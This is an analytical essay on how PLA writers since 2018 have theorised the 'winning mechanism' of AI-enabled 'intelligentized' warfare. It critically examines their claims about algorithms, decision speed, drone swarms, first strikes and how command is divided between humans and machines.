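# "Winning Mechanisms of Intelligentized Warfare" in Chinese Military Writing on AI

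## What a "winning mechanism" is and how the phrase came to be applied to AI

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons to bring about. Since about 2018, officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have published many articles on it, most of them in the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily. Much of this writing is about what the "winning mechanism" (制胜机理, *zhisheng jili*) of such a war will be. The phrase means the causal process by which one side's advantages turn into victory. The writers assume that this process differs from one era of war to the next, which would mean that an army could prepare very well for the old process and still lose.

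### The term and its neighbours

Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi give an unusually explicit definition in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Design War Well by Stressing the Main Contents"), published in the PLA Daily on 20 June 2019. They define a winning mechanism as the necessary process and manner by which the various factors in a war bring about victory. They place it inside "war design" (战争设计), their term for working out a future war in advance and building forces to suit it. War design has five parts: judging the form of warfare, predicting the war itself (its opponent, cause, scale, duration and place), grasping the winning mechanism, developing a concept of how to fight, and building the forces that the concept calls for. The winning mechanism is central because planners use it to identify what will decide the war they have predicted, and the concept and forces are supposed to follow from that.

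Wang and colleagues hold that the answers to two questions, "what is it?" and "what is to be done?", together make up the winning mechanism. The laws of war (战争规律) answer the first and cover the causes, nature, features and direction of change of war as a whole. The laws of guiding war (战争指导规律) answer the second and cover how to conduct war.

The term is easy to misread because it is part description and part instruction. In the title of a January 2019 article, Li Minghai of the PLA National Defence University asked where the winning mechanism of intelligentized war is changing. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he had called AI a key "war-winning mechanism" for China. The report thus presented a question about what decides wars, whoever fights them, as a plan for a Chinese weapon.

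A "way to victory" (制胜之道) is a more practical idea. Writing on drones and defences against them, a contributor to the PLA Daily (2021) told commanders to learn the inner mechanisms and regular features of both kinds of operation before looking for the way to win, by using their own strengths and striking where the enemy is weak. A "winning element" (制胜要素) is an ingredient, such as data or computing power. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a survey of 52 Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA, quotes Li Dapeng, who calls algorithms, computing power and data the "key" to the problem of the winning mechanism. These ingredients become a mechanism only when somebody explains how they combine to beat an enemy, and a fair number of the articles list them without explaining this.

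The writers also use related terms interchangeably. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite articles by Li Minghai and Chen Dongheng with "winning mechanism" in their titles, one by Yang Wenzhe with "way to victory" and one by Chai Shan with "essence of winning" (制胜精髓), and all four discuss largely the same subjects. Searching only for the exact phrase will miss part of the debate.

### Why a new technology should mean a new mechanism

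The search for a mechanism rests on the premises that technology changes the form of warfare, that each form has its own winning mechanism, and that an army that finds the mechanism first can prepare for it first.

The idea that technology changes the form of warfare is Marxist in origin, and PLA writers like to point this out. The PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) ("Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization") opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that once an army uses a technical advance, the advance changes the way of fighting almost by force, and often against the commander's will. This applies historical materialism to armies, in that the means of fighting shape how soldiers organise and fight, much as the means of production shape a society. In *The Chinese Way of War* (2020), Timothy Thomas, an American analyst of Chinese and Russian military writing, recounts that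 the PLA strategist Li Bingyan paraphrased Engels in 2002 to complain that his colleagues treated war as a battle of wits and neglected technology.

Wang and colleagues define a form of warfare (战争形态) as a historical stage of war marked chiefly by the technology of its main weapons. They divide it into three aspects: the equipment, the organisation of forces and the way of using them. Change in the equipment is fundamental, and the other two follow from it. A new form exists when all three have changed in kind, one after another. By this test they count four forms so far: war with cold weapons (blades and bows), war with hot weapons (gunpowder), mechanized war and informatized war.

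Chinese military writers argue that each form of war has its own winning mechanism, mostly by pointing to the last two transitions. As Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise the Chinese view, machines replaced human strength in mechanized war, and victory depended on the mobility and range of tanks, ships and aircraft and the destructive power of their ammunition. In informatized war, which took shape from the 1990s, networks linked these platforms into one operational system (作战体系), and the side that gathered information and denied it to the enemy won. In intelligentized war, the next step, AI takes over functions that people used to perform with only assistance from information systems. A contributor to the PLA Daily (2020) instead sorted the eras by what a force must control, writing that command of the sea, the air and the land ruled the battlefield in the mechanized era, and that command of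 information, cognition and intelligence would rule it in the informatized era.

That last sentence puts intelligence under *informatized* war, and in April 2020 at that, when the debate on intelligentized war was well under way. The boundary was never firm. Wang and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that war was moving towards an advanced stage of informatized war with ever clearer intelligentized features, which stops short of announcing a fifth form. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, went further the other way. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of Warfare and Its Strategic Significance"), examined the operational system at three levels and found that AI matters at every one:

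- Individual units become more capable, and unmanned ones cheaper.
- The structure of the force shifts towards decentralised networks, which are more flexible and survive attack better.
- The process of fighting speeds up, because AI shortens the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop).

They still concluded that the result would be informatized war with intelligent units.

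Their three levels match the three aspects in the PLA test fairly closely, so the disagreement is about whether the changes AI brings amount to a change in kind, not about what AI does. The test provides no way to measure that. If Jia and Wang are right, the whole literature may have no new mechanism to find, only the old one (better information, better used) running faster.

The third premise, that finding the mechanism early gives an army an advantage, draws on Mao Zedong and on professional pride. Wang and colleagues quote Mao's 1938 warning that an army that does not forecast war can only follow along behind it. On China's National Day in 2019, the PLA Daily (2019) printed statements by military researchers. One, Wu Yongliang, wrote that first-rate armies design war, second-rate armies cope with it and third-rate armies follow behind. Another, Zhang Zhanqi, promised to study the winning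 mechanisms of modern war in depth.

The best objection to this confidence appeared in the same issue of the newspaper as the definition of 20 June 2019. Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, asked why new operational theories so often fail on the training ground. He wrote that much of the PLA's theory came from other countries' high-technology wars, while the PLA had no wars of its own to learn from and had not yet fought even one typical mechanized war. He described brigade exercises in which the attackers followed theory and looked for the one node whose loss would bring the defence down, but could not find it. The defenders told him that they could lose their command post and still win, because their battalions and companies knew how to fight on without it. Hu concluded that a principle that holds for a whole campaign need not hold for a brigade. His objection applies even more to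 intelligentized war, because there was even less experience of it to study.

### From informatized to intelligentized war

The question is older than the interest in AI. Thomas counted 21 articles on "high-tech" war in the journal *China Military Science* between 1999 and 2003, with titles on the "features and laws" of such wars and on the fundamentals that affect their outcome. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science, then included the theory of successive forms of war in its *战略学* (2013), known in English as *The Science of Military Strategy*. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("The Impact of AI on Military Affairs as Seen by the PLA"), Iida (2020) explains that the book lists matter, energy and information as the constituents of war. Armies in mechanized wars won by using matter and energy to destroy people and things, and advances in information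 technology then brought informatized war. Under this scheme, writers who wanted to propose another form of war only had to add another constituent, and AI could serve as one.

In January 2016, Pang Hongliang wrote in the PLA Daily that an "intelligentized military revolution" was dawning. The political signal followed on 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Nineteenth Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Military intelligentization (军事智能化), which Pollpeter and Kerrigan take to cover every military use of AI, is a broader term than intelligentized warfare. Xi had therefore told the PLA what to build but left open what would decide a future war. Two weeks later he visited the joint operations command centre, where, according to the internal text of his speech in *On Strengthening and Revitalizing the Armed Forces (2)*,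 he asked his officers whether they were ready if war came now, and whether they could win.

Researchers took up the part that Xi had left open. By November 2018 the phrase had appeared in a PLA Daily headline, which Thomas translates as "The Winning Mechanism of Conventional Warfighting Will Be Disrupted". In that article, Chou Hao and Liang Kui ranked superiority in AI above superiority in information. Li Minghai's article followed on 15 January 2019, Chai Shan's in June and Yang Wenzhe's in October. In *算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響*, the Chinese version of their essay on Li's idea of an "algorithm game", Wang and Dotson (2019) identify him as then a senior colonel and deputy director of the centre for war and crisis response at the National Defence University's College of National Security. In January 2020 Yang and two co-authors added a companion piece on what does *not* change in intelligentized war.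 Chen Dongheng, who had written on military intelligentization in the Party newspaper *Study Times* as early as December 2017, published his article on the winning mechanism there in March 2020. These writers belong to a fairly small circle. In the CNA sample, the PLA Daily alone printed 69 per cent of the articles, and people at the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter.

Official language changed more slowly. In its defence white paper of 24 July 2019, the Chinese government wrote for the first time that signs of intelligentized war were appearing. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, called this the paper's most notable point. *習近平主政時期武器裝備現代化發展* ("The Modernization of Weapons and Equipment in the Xi Jinping Era"; Chen, Chang and Wu, 2022) records that in October 2020 Xi called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and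 intelligentization. "Integrated" here means that the PLA should pursue all three at once rather than one after another. A month later China's defence ministry stated that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization, and that intelligent systems had become a major trend worldwide. The same month, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued trial guidelines for joint operations.

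Another *Science of Military Strategy* came out in 2020, but it is the National Defence University's textbook, not a new edition of the academy's book, so differences between the 2013 and 2020 volumes are weak evidence that any one institution changed its views.

The PLA's published vocabulary does not show that it has officially moved on to intelligentized warfare. Chai and Hsieh (2024), two analysts at a Taiwanese defence institute, still gave the strategic guideline as winning informatized wars in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* ("The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization"), and thought that the PLA might yet rewrite it for intelligentized ones. In November 2026 the PLA issued a new edition of its official dictionary of military terms, the first since 2011. Kang and Jia (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* ("New Words and Meanings in the New Dictionary of Military Terms"), report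 that more than 80 per cent of the content is new, including the term "saturation attack by unmanned swarms". Yet an expert who helped to compile the dictionary described its purpose as serving joint operations "under future informatized conditions". Ten years after Pang's article, the PLA studies intelligentized war and partly equips itself for it, but its official framework is still based on informatized war.

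### The phrase in 2026

Some recent writing repeats the older formula. Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarizes a PLA Daily article, republished by the *People's Daily* in January 2026, as treating data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat. Apart from networks, this list is close to the one from 2019. In November, the PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026) ("Intelligent Technology Enables the Application of Military Theory") opened with the familiar premise that intelligent technology keeps reshaping war's inner mechanism.

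In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the Change in Ways of Knowing in Intelligentized War"), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) apply the theory of forms to the way commanders understand a war. Commanders used to piece together a picture from too little information, but now they have so much that software must filter out the noise. They can also consult large AI models that hold the experience of past wars and exercises. Zhang and Meng advise against searching for the best plan, because the variables multiply and the answer keeps changing during the fight. A commander should instead have the system quickly list the options and estimate the odds and likely losses of each, then choose the most adaptable. This is a more modest view of AI than the hope that better computation would reveal the winning plan.

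Yuan Yi, whose name is also on the 2019 definition, makes the boldest new use of the phrase in *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age"), written with Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei and published by China Military Online in November 2026. The three keep the old rule that the fast beat the slow but change what speed refers to. In mechanized war, the advantage came from fast troops and weapons, and in informatized war, from an operational system that ran fast. In intelligentized war, they argue, it comes from having the system that *evolves* fastest during the fighting.

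They reason that in peacetime an army has little true data about its enemy, so its systems learn slowly. Once fighting starts, every engagement reveals how the enemy's equipment performs and which tactics it had held back, and a small sample of data becomes a large one. Platforms can learn from this data on their own, engineers can test improved software on a digital copy of the battlefield, and one aircraft can share its lessons with others through a cloud within minutes. By this reasoning, a secret weapon or tactic surprises the enemy only once, and perhaps only in one place. Neither of two similarly strong opponents can expect a quick win, so the side that improves faster pulls further ahead the longer the war lasts.

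Yuan and colleagues start from fairly solid evidence, the recent local wars in which drones and counter-drone defences repeatedly adapted. The rest of their argument is less secure. The aircraft that update one another in mid-battle are from a scenario they imagine, and sharing those updates depends on communications that an enemy will attack, as they recommend doing to the other side. Both armies also get data from the fighting, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain why the slower learner could not copy the faster one and catch up. But they do break with much of the writing of 2018 to 2020, which prized ever quicker strikes and decisions. They write that strike speed and the running speed of the operational system are already close to their physical limits, and that the returns from raising them further are falling steeply.

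## Victory through better algorithms and faster decisions

Li Minghai argued in 2019 that war would change from a confrontation between operational systems into an "algorithm game" (算法博弈). Each side would use software to analyze the battlefield and propose moves, and the side with the better software would win. Wang and Dotson quote him as writing that this side could predict the situation quickly and accurately, work out the best way to fight, and perhaps win before any fighting. Li also expected machines to do most of the combat and a "digital staff" to take over some of the decisions.

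The name comes from algorithmic game theory, a field that combines computer science, game theory and behavioural economics to study how competing parties choose their strategies. Li uses it more loosely, for almost any contest between two sides' software. Eastwood (2019), in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, traces the idea to earlier work by Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, two Chinese researchers who had written that future combat would depend on how fast and how well each side understood the situation, and on disrupting the enemy's understanding. Li added quantum computers, which would produce fresh plans whenever the enemy changed position, and a "cloud brain", which would connect troops, decisions and weapon controls. Eastwood thinks this is decades away and points out that Li gave no concrete steps for building it.

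### Data, algorithms and computing power

Chai Shan wrote that more complete data, stronger computing power and more advanced algorithms each raise "the probability of victory", in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's translation. Li Dapeng described data as the resource, algorithms as the intelligence and computing power as the speed. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science focused on data, and wanted the PLA to combine its separate databases in common formats so that software could read the records and learn from them.

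Chai Shan's claim gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it leaves open whether one ingredient can make up for another. He also wrote that an army cannot fight an intelligentized war without strong computing power, however good its data and algorithms. That suggests the three multiply rather than add, so a serious shortage of one reduces the value of the others. If so, the formula is awkward for China. Chai and Hsieh judged in 2024 that China would stay behind the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology controls. They thought the PLA could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new tactics. Chai Shan's formula doesn't account for either approach, though both may be sensible ways to win.

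Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020), in *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building the Advantage Chain of Future Operations"), come closer to describing a mechanism because they assign data, computing power, algorithms and weapons to stages of the OODA loop. They write that informatized war has a "human in the loop" while intelligentized war has "data in the loop", and conclude that the two sides will first fight over control of data. In their account, satellites, drones and underwater sensors gather the data, and computing power is used to merge the different types and recognise targets in them. Algorithms search for connections that a staff officer would miss, and train against simulated opponents until their recommendations are useful. Weapons receive their routes and attack plans in advance and correct their aim as they approach. Li and Zhao want to trap the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting,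 so that he never reaches a decision.

They call "intelligence supremacy" (制智权) the key support for all this. The term extends a familiar series that runs from firepower through command of the land, sea and air to command of information. The PLA Daily contributor who sorted the eras by type of command in April 2020 also wrote that information superiority gives a force the advantage in combat, while intelligence supremacy lets it control the battlefield.

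The analogy with command of the air is imperfect because the writers don't say how to tell who holds intelligence supremacy. Command of the air is visible, because one side's aircraft fly and the other's mostly don't. If the only sign of intelligence supremacy is who wins, the concept can't explain why that side won. Intelligence supremacy also depends on the previous supremacy in the series, because an army that has lost its sensors and networks has little data for its algorithms to process.

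### From sensors to paralysis

The causal chain in these writings starts with more sensors. A 2021 PLA Daily article on precision strikes predicts that many different unmanned scouts will fill the blind spots of existing reconnaissance, while software matches their reports with images, text and public sources from the internet. It cites the American search for Osama bin Laden as an example of what big data can find. The example is doubtful, since most public accounts credit years of work on identifying his courier.

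A better example, from Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao, is finding an enemy who keeps radio silence. In peacetime, receivers repeatedly record the radio, television and satellite signals already present in an area, and software builds a detailed picture of how they normally look. In wartime, the software discards the known civilian sources and compares the rest with the peacetime picture, a comparison staff could not make by hand in time to be useful. Small anomalies may then reveal a stealthy attacker who transmits nothing.

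Faster processing is the second step in the argument. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report the claim that part of the fog of war is data nobody has had time to process, and that better algorithms can clear this part. Whereas informatized war sped up the transmission of information, intelligentized war is supposed to speed up the whole OODA loop, and some writers expect decisions to take milliseconds or even nanoseconds. The quicker side would then gain the initiative, because its opponent would keep responding to a situation that had already changed.

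The last link is paralysis of the enemy, which an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes as the PLA's objective in using algorithms, autonomous systems and human-machine teams together. The PLA's ultimate aim appears to be to adapt its operational system faster than the enemy can adapt his. Jia and Wang, who doubt much else in this literature, accept that a side whose decision loop is far slower can suffer systemic collapse.

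But speed paralyses an enemy only if the quick decisions hit something the enemy can't do without. Jia and Wang list command centres, surveillance and communications equipment, and major weapons platforms such as aircraft carriers. The attackers in Hu Jian's brigade exercises looked for a node like this and couldn't find one. A faster loop would have let them search more often, but that would have helped only if such a node existed.

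Wang and Dotson see another possible use for Li's algorithms in "war control", which the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes as the ability to adjust the intensity and scope of fighting so that it serves policy without threatening the nation's survival, setting off crises or badly damaging the economy and national development. To do this, a commander has to direct his own forces and narrow the enemy's choices by attacking its weapons and information systems. That requires good predictions of how the enemy will react, which Li's algorithms are meant to provide. Wang and Dotson make this connection themselves, and note that neither idea had entered formal PLA doctrine as far as they knew.

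### What the cycle times measure

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu give the most striking numbers for the thesis in *警惕智能化作战新挑战* ("Beware the New Challenges of Intelligentized Operations"), published in the PLA Daily on 18 May 2021. They list the length of the OODA cycle in five wars and conclude that war is entering an age of "instant kills". The last column below is calculated by division.

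| War | Cycle time given | Times shorter than in the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | – |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | about 2 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time | no figure |

Li and colleagues give no source for the figures and don't define where a cycle starts or ends. The figures probably don't measure the same thing. Three days sounds like the time to plan and carry out a large programme of air attacks, and ten minutes like the time from spotting one target to striking it. "Near real time" in Nagorno-Karabakh refers to drones that carry both the camera and the weapon, which shortens the delay because nobody has to pass the target to another unit.

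The dates are a bigger problem for the thesis. By these figures, the cycle shortened by a factor of 432 between 1991 and 2003, before the kind of AI these writers have in mind existed. Networks, precision weapons and armed drones can account for most of that change, so the figures are better evidence for informatized war than for intelligentized war.

It also doesn't show how much time an algorithm could still save. In an invented example, a force needs 10 minutes for a full cycle, and its commander spends 2 of them deciding. If software decides instantly, the cycle still takes 8 minutes, and the force completes 7.5 cycles an hour instead of 6. More generally, if deciding takes up a fraction *p* of a cycle of length *T*, even instant decisions leave a cycle of *T*(1 − *p*).

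Li Wei and Zhao would presumably reply, fairly, that AI shortens the other steps too. Suppose that observing and orienting take 5 of the remaining 8 minutes and that software reduces them to 1. The cycle drops to 4 minutes, but the weapon needs 3 of those to reach its target, and better software barely shortens that time. The human decision's share of the cycle also varies with the kind of combat. Jia and Wang point out that a modern fighter's sensors already build up a picture faster than its pilot can act on it, so in air combat the human decision may be the slowest step, and automating it would gain much more than in the example.

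The value of a faster cycle depends on the target. Cutting the cycle from 10 minutes to 8 turns a miss into a hit against a launcher that moves every 9 minutes, but makes no difference against one that moves every 5 minutes or a bunker that never moves. Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao made a related point on the same page of the PLA Daily. They advised units to concentrate, strike and scatter again before the enemy could complete one OODA loop. They also recalled that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests and, by their figure, kept more than 80 per cent of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. The neighbouring article gives a cycle of only three hours for that war, in Kosovo, but much of what NATO needed to observe was hidden.

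By November 2026, Yuan Yi and his co-authors had accepted that a shorter loop brings diminishing returns, but the older thesis still shapes how others see the PLA. Chang Chih-wei's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* ("A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming"), published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, describes Chinese wargames built around data and the algorithm game. Chang warns that their decision systems can shorten the loop and also guess where things are when information is missing, and he fears the second ability more. If he is right, Taiwan could no longer count on preserving its forces by hiding them, and the PLA could counter the Yugoslav method.

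### Swarms

A swarm is a large group of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the articles discussed swarms more than any other kind of unmanned operation. Lu Zhisheng wrote in 2018 that swarms would turn an advantage in quantity into one in quality. Tao Liang describes thousands of drones attacking at once and exhausting a small number of expensive defences.

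Jia and Wang support this with Lanchester's square law, a model of combat between two forces that shoot at each other, in which a force's strength grows roughly with the square of its numbers. (They call the growth exponential, but it is quadratic.) If 100 drones meet 50 equally good ones, the larger group has four times the strength, and each of the 50 would have to be four times as effective to restore the balance. The law thus shows how much quality a given advantage in numbers can replace. But it assumes that every drone can find and attack any enemy, which jamming or a badly timed arrival can prevent.

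AI matters here mainly because it makes large numbers of drones affordable. Each fighter pilot takes about five years and several million dollars to train, but developers can copy a trained program into every drone. Jia and Wang cite ALPHA, an American air-combat program that beat experienced pilots in simulation and could run on a $35 computer. A swarm can also survive the loss of any single drone, since the others can take over its work.

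The drones themselves are harder to make cheap. Jia and Wang quote the Israeli analyst Amos Yadlin's objection that physics forces weapon designers to make trade-offs, so no swarm can be cheap, light, fast, clever, long-ranged and powerful at once. A great power will still need airfields, aircraft carriers and large radars. In April 2023 a contributor to the PLA Daily admitted that current unmanned platforms had little intelligence or autonomy and were poorly suited to a fast, heavily contested battlefield.

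The enemy can build swarms too. In Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the PLA Daily, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with several kinds of drone, and Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. Tao himself predicted wars of attrition between swarms. Victory would then go largely to the side that could replace its losses faster, as it did in mechanized warfare. Li Minghai, however, expected AI to let smaller and fewer units do the work of larger ones, so the writers disagree on whether numbers will matter more.

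### The advantage of striking first

If a fast and accurate attack can paralyse an operational system, the side that attacks first may never face an effective counterattack. One author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, whose name they give as both Chong Zhiqiang and Dong Zhiqiang, wrote that intelligentized war would further strengthen the ability to strike first, which he called the "eternal winning mechanism". A mechanism that has always decided wars can't be what sets intelligentized war apart, so on this view AI increases an old advantage. Another author in the survey, Wang Ronghui, described autonomous weapons that hide near their targets across a wide area until they are ordered to attack together.

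Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020), in *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the Risks of Intelligentization"), follow the same reasoning and find it alarming. They imagine an automated battlefield where AI quickly identifies targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plans the strikes. The opponent has less time to respond, so each side feels more pressure to shoot first, and a machine's misjudgement could be catastrophic. Cheap drones also make war less costly to start, and a drone on a scouting mission can look like the beginning of an attack. They compare the arms race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each great power would be safer if all of them held back unreliable systems, but none dares to fall behind.

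Jia and Wang expect the opposite. China and the United States can each already destroy the key nodes of the other's operational system with conventional weapons. AI will make both better at it, so both will have more to lose from a war and deterrence will be stronger. They add that nuclear weapons will remain safe from such attacks, because drones with conventional warheads can't break hardened silos or find every mobile launcher in a mountain tunnel or every missile submarine in the ocean.

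Jia and Wang make a stronger case about nuclear deterrence than about conventional deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. But they expect AI to make key nodes easier to destroy without making them much easier to protect. A country that loses its nodes first may therefore lose its means of conventional retaliation. They suggest that self-organising swarms could one day survive and hit back, but present this as a distant possibility. Until then, their account fits Xu and Yang's fear at least as well as their own optimism.

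### Objections to the thesis

Jia and Wang expect war to stay informatized because they see AI as an "enabler" of the existing operational system. AI acts through sensors, networks and weapons that informatization has already supplied, and they regard it as a branch of information technology, not as a new foundation on the scale of gunpowder, engines or computers. They also criticise the opposing side's evidence, especially a 2016 newspaper article by Yuan Yi. Yuan inferred a coming transformation of command from the AlphaGo program's recent victory over a champion at Go, a board game that, unlike war, has fixed rules and a clear score.

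PLA theorists can reply that the answer depends on how far AI develops. Iida reports that they thought the change could be revolutionary if the technology advanced far enough. Progress in AI since 2020 has strengthened this reply. Jia and Wang described AI as a tool suited to bounded tasks such as board games and image recognition, which fitted the systems of 2020 much better than it fits today's, though they allowed that a sudden leap might come. Their points about range, energy and the size of radars don't depend on the state of AI and are as good now as they were then.

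A more damaging objection to Li Minghai's version appeared on the same page as Xu and Yang's article. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, writing about computer wargames, argue that the results of complex military events vary randomly over a wide range, so even the average of many simulated runs can be far from what happens. Better data and models can remove errors but not this randomness. Hu and Wang advise using simulations to understand a problem and find its winning mechanism, and warn against using them to forecast results. They think wargames became less effective as they became computerized, and note that the most famous successes, such as the rehearsals for Pearl Harbor, came before computers. If they are right, an algorithm can at best improve a commander's odds, and no amount of computing power will make "winning before fighting" possible.

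PLA authors also acknowledge that AI can fail. Those in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey write that it needs electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack, and that it performs badly in situations outside its training. Xu and Yang add that "poisoned" data can mislead it, and that several AI systems on one battlefield may interfere with each other in ways that nobody has tested. Li Shihua and colleagues call such systems black boxes whose conclusions people can't explain or reliably predict.

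The slower side can try to exploit these weaknesses. Li Shihua and colleagues expect intelligentized war to produce its own countermeasures, including false data meant to cause errors in the enemy's software. Chang recommends that Taiwan's navy use false data too, along with tactical deception. An army that relies on a very fast decision loop is especially vulnerable because it acts on false information before anyone has had time to question it. Checking the information would sacrifice some of the speed that was supposed to win the war, and none of these writers works out how much speed a commander should give up.

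## Human command and the attack on the enemy's mind

Most PLA writers expect machines to do much of the fighting in an intelligentized war, but they still regard war as a contest between people. They conclude that people should stay in command on their own side, and that the enemy's mind is worth attacking directly, since people decide when to stop fighting. These conclusions are in tension, because an army that lets machines make its decisions leaves its enemy fewer minds to attack.

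### The case for human command

Human-machine teaming (人机协同) is the division of sensing, deciding and fighting between people and AI systems. It comes up in 34 of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed, and most of the writers want people to have the leading role. They argue that people design, build and manage the machines, that war is ultimately about influencing people, and that machines lack human creativity and flexibility.

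Li Xu argues that human commanders are better at devising stratagems, seizing brief opportunities and acting unpredictably, and at finding the "Achilles heel" of the enemy's intelligent weapons. This argument from creativity matters more than the arguments that people design the machines and that the enemy is human, because it bears on who would make the better decision during the fighting. But it depends on how good AI is, and it was stronger in 2019, when Li wrote, than it is now. The other two arguments don't prove much about command, since an engineer who builds an air-defence system in peacetime needn't be there when it fires, and a fully automatic army could still frighten people into surrender.

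This thinking draws on Mao's doctrine in *On Protracted War* (1938) that weapons are important but people decide wars. Several of the writers repeat that people will remain the "decisive factor" however good AI becomes. The doctrine suits an army that remembers beating better-armed enemies. Ma Rongsheng, for example, writes that political conviction, daring and flexible tactics will still let a weaker force defeat a stronger one. Mao's doctrine is harder to reconcile with Engels's claim that new technology forces changes in the way of fighting. Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao try to combine the two, writing that technology determines tactics but that only human initiative turns a technology into a way of defeating an enemy.

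Yang and Zuo also say the ethics of war require human control. This is probably the strongest argument for it, because it would hold even if machines made better decisions. Two PLA Daily contributors explained in April 2020 that when an intelligent weapon goes wrong, its designers, manufacturers, managers, users and supervisors all share the responsibility, and each of them feels little of it. Under human control, at least the commander who gave the order can be held to account.

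### The case for taking people out of the loop

The opposing argument is mostly about speed. Dong Jianmin writes that the battlefield will change faster than the human brain can follow, so decisions that depend on the commander alone will come too late. Chai Shan expects automated command systems to complete the OODA loop so quickly that they replace people.

Li Minghai predicts that people and machines will swap roles, with people supporting the decisions that machines make. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the English version of Iida's 2020 essay, outlines Li's three types of "intelligentized decision." In human-machine decisions, people handle whatever needs artistry and machines do the calculations. In cloud-brain decisions, the network that links scattered units plays the central role in command. In neural-network decisions, which Li says depend on further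 advances, AI settles strategic questions without human involvement.

Li's evidence for this last type is AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He concludes that neural networks able to improve themselves and decide strategy will take people "out of the loop". But AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, not by acting before Lee could react, since Go players take turns. The match is therefore decent evidence against the claim that machines can't be creative, but it isn't evidence that commanders are too slow. Li, like Yuan Yi, also faces the objection that war doesn't have fixed rules as Go does.

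He Lei writes that autonomous systems will replace people wherever they can. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expect command to move from a "human-oriented and AI-assisted" model to one centred on AI. They say weapons with "higher-level AI" will coordinate operations, follow the situation, set the pace of battle and make the decisions.

These writers don't form a separate camp, however. He Lei also expects people to keep working behind the scenes as commanders and staff officers, which suggests he is thinking more of soldiers leaving the battlefield than of generals leaving headquarters. Pollpeter and Kerrigan even cite Li Minghai and Chai Shan among those who think machines can't replace human ingenuity. Much of the dispute is therefore about which decisions machines will take over, and when.

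### Who would decide what

Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science give the most detailed answer, which Iida summarises. They think AI should have the central role at the tactical level (single engagements), with command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where people react too slowly. At the campaign level, they think commanders could hand over part of the planning, task assignment and resource allocation to AI. At the strategic level, they want people to keep control of personnel, of when to start and end combat, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties. They would keep AI in an auxiliary role there even if the technology improved rapidly.

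Other writers draw the line elsewhere. The table runs from the most human control to the least.

| Writers | What people decide | What machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| Li Xu | Whether to begin an operation, and every combat order, at all levels of command | How to carry out the orders |
| Wei Dong and Kai Gao | Deployment, targets, missions and what counts as success | The conduct of reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment |
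| Yuan Yun and colleagues | Strategy, most of the campaign, and politically sensitive or complex engagements | Most tactical actions, including the choice of target and permission to fire |
| Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei | Goals, software and data | How to accomplish the mission |
| Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen (future systems) | Little during the fighting | Coordination, pace and combat decisions |

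The main disagreement is over who chooses targets. Wei and Kai leave the choice to people, while Yuan and colleagues let the system choose and fire in most tactical actions. They make an exception for politically sensitive cases, but somebody has to recognise such a case before the system fires. If an automatic battery shoots down a foreign patrol aircraft, it may start a war, a decision Yuan and colleagues reserve for humans. The obvious remedy is to fix in advance where and when the system may fire by itself. Commanders would then exercise much of their control before the engagement, and the division between levels would matter less than the quality of those rules.

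Requiring a person to approve each target may not prevent errors if the person has too little time to check. If a system proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them, the officer has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but rarely enough to find an error. The officer would formally follow Li Xu's rule, but the system would in effect make most of the decisions.

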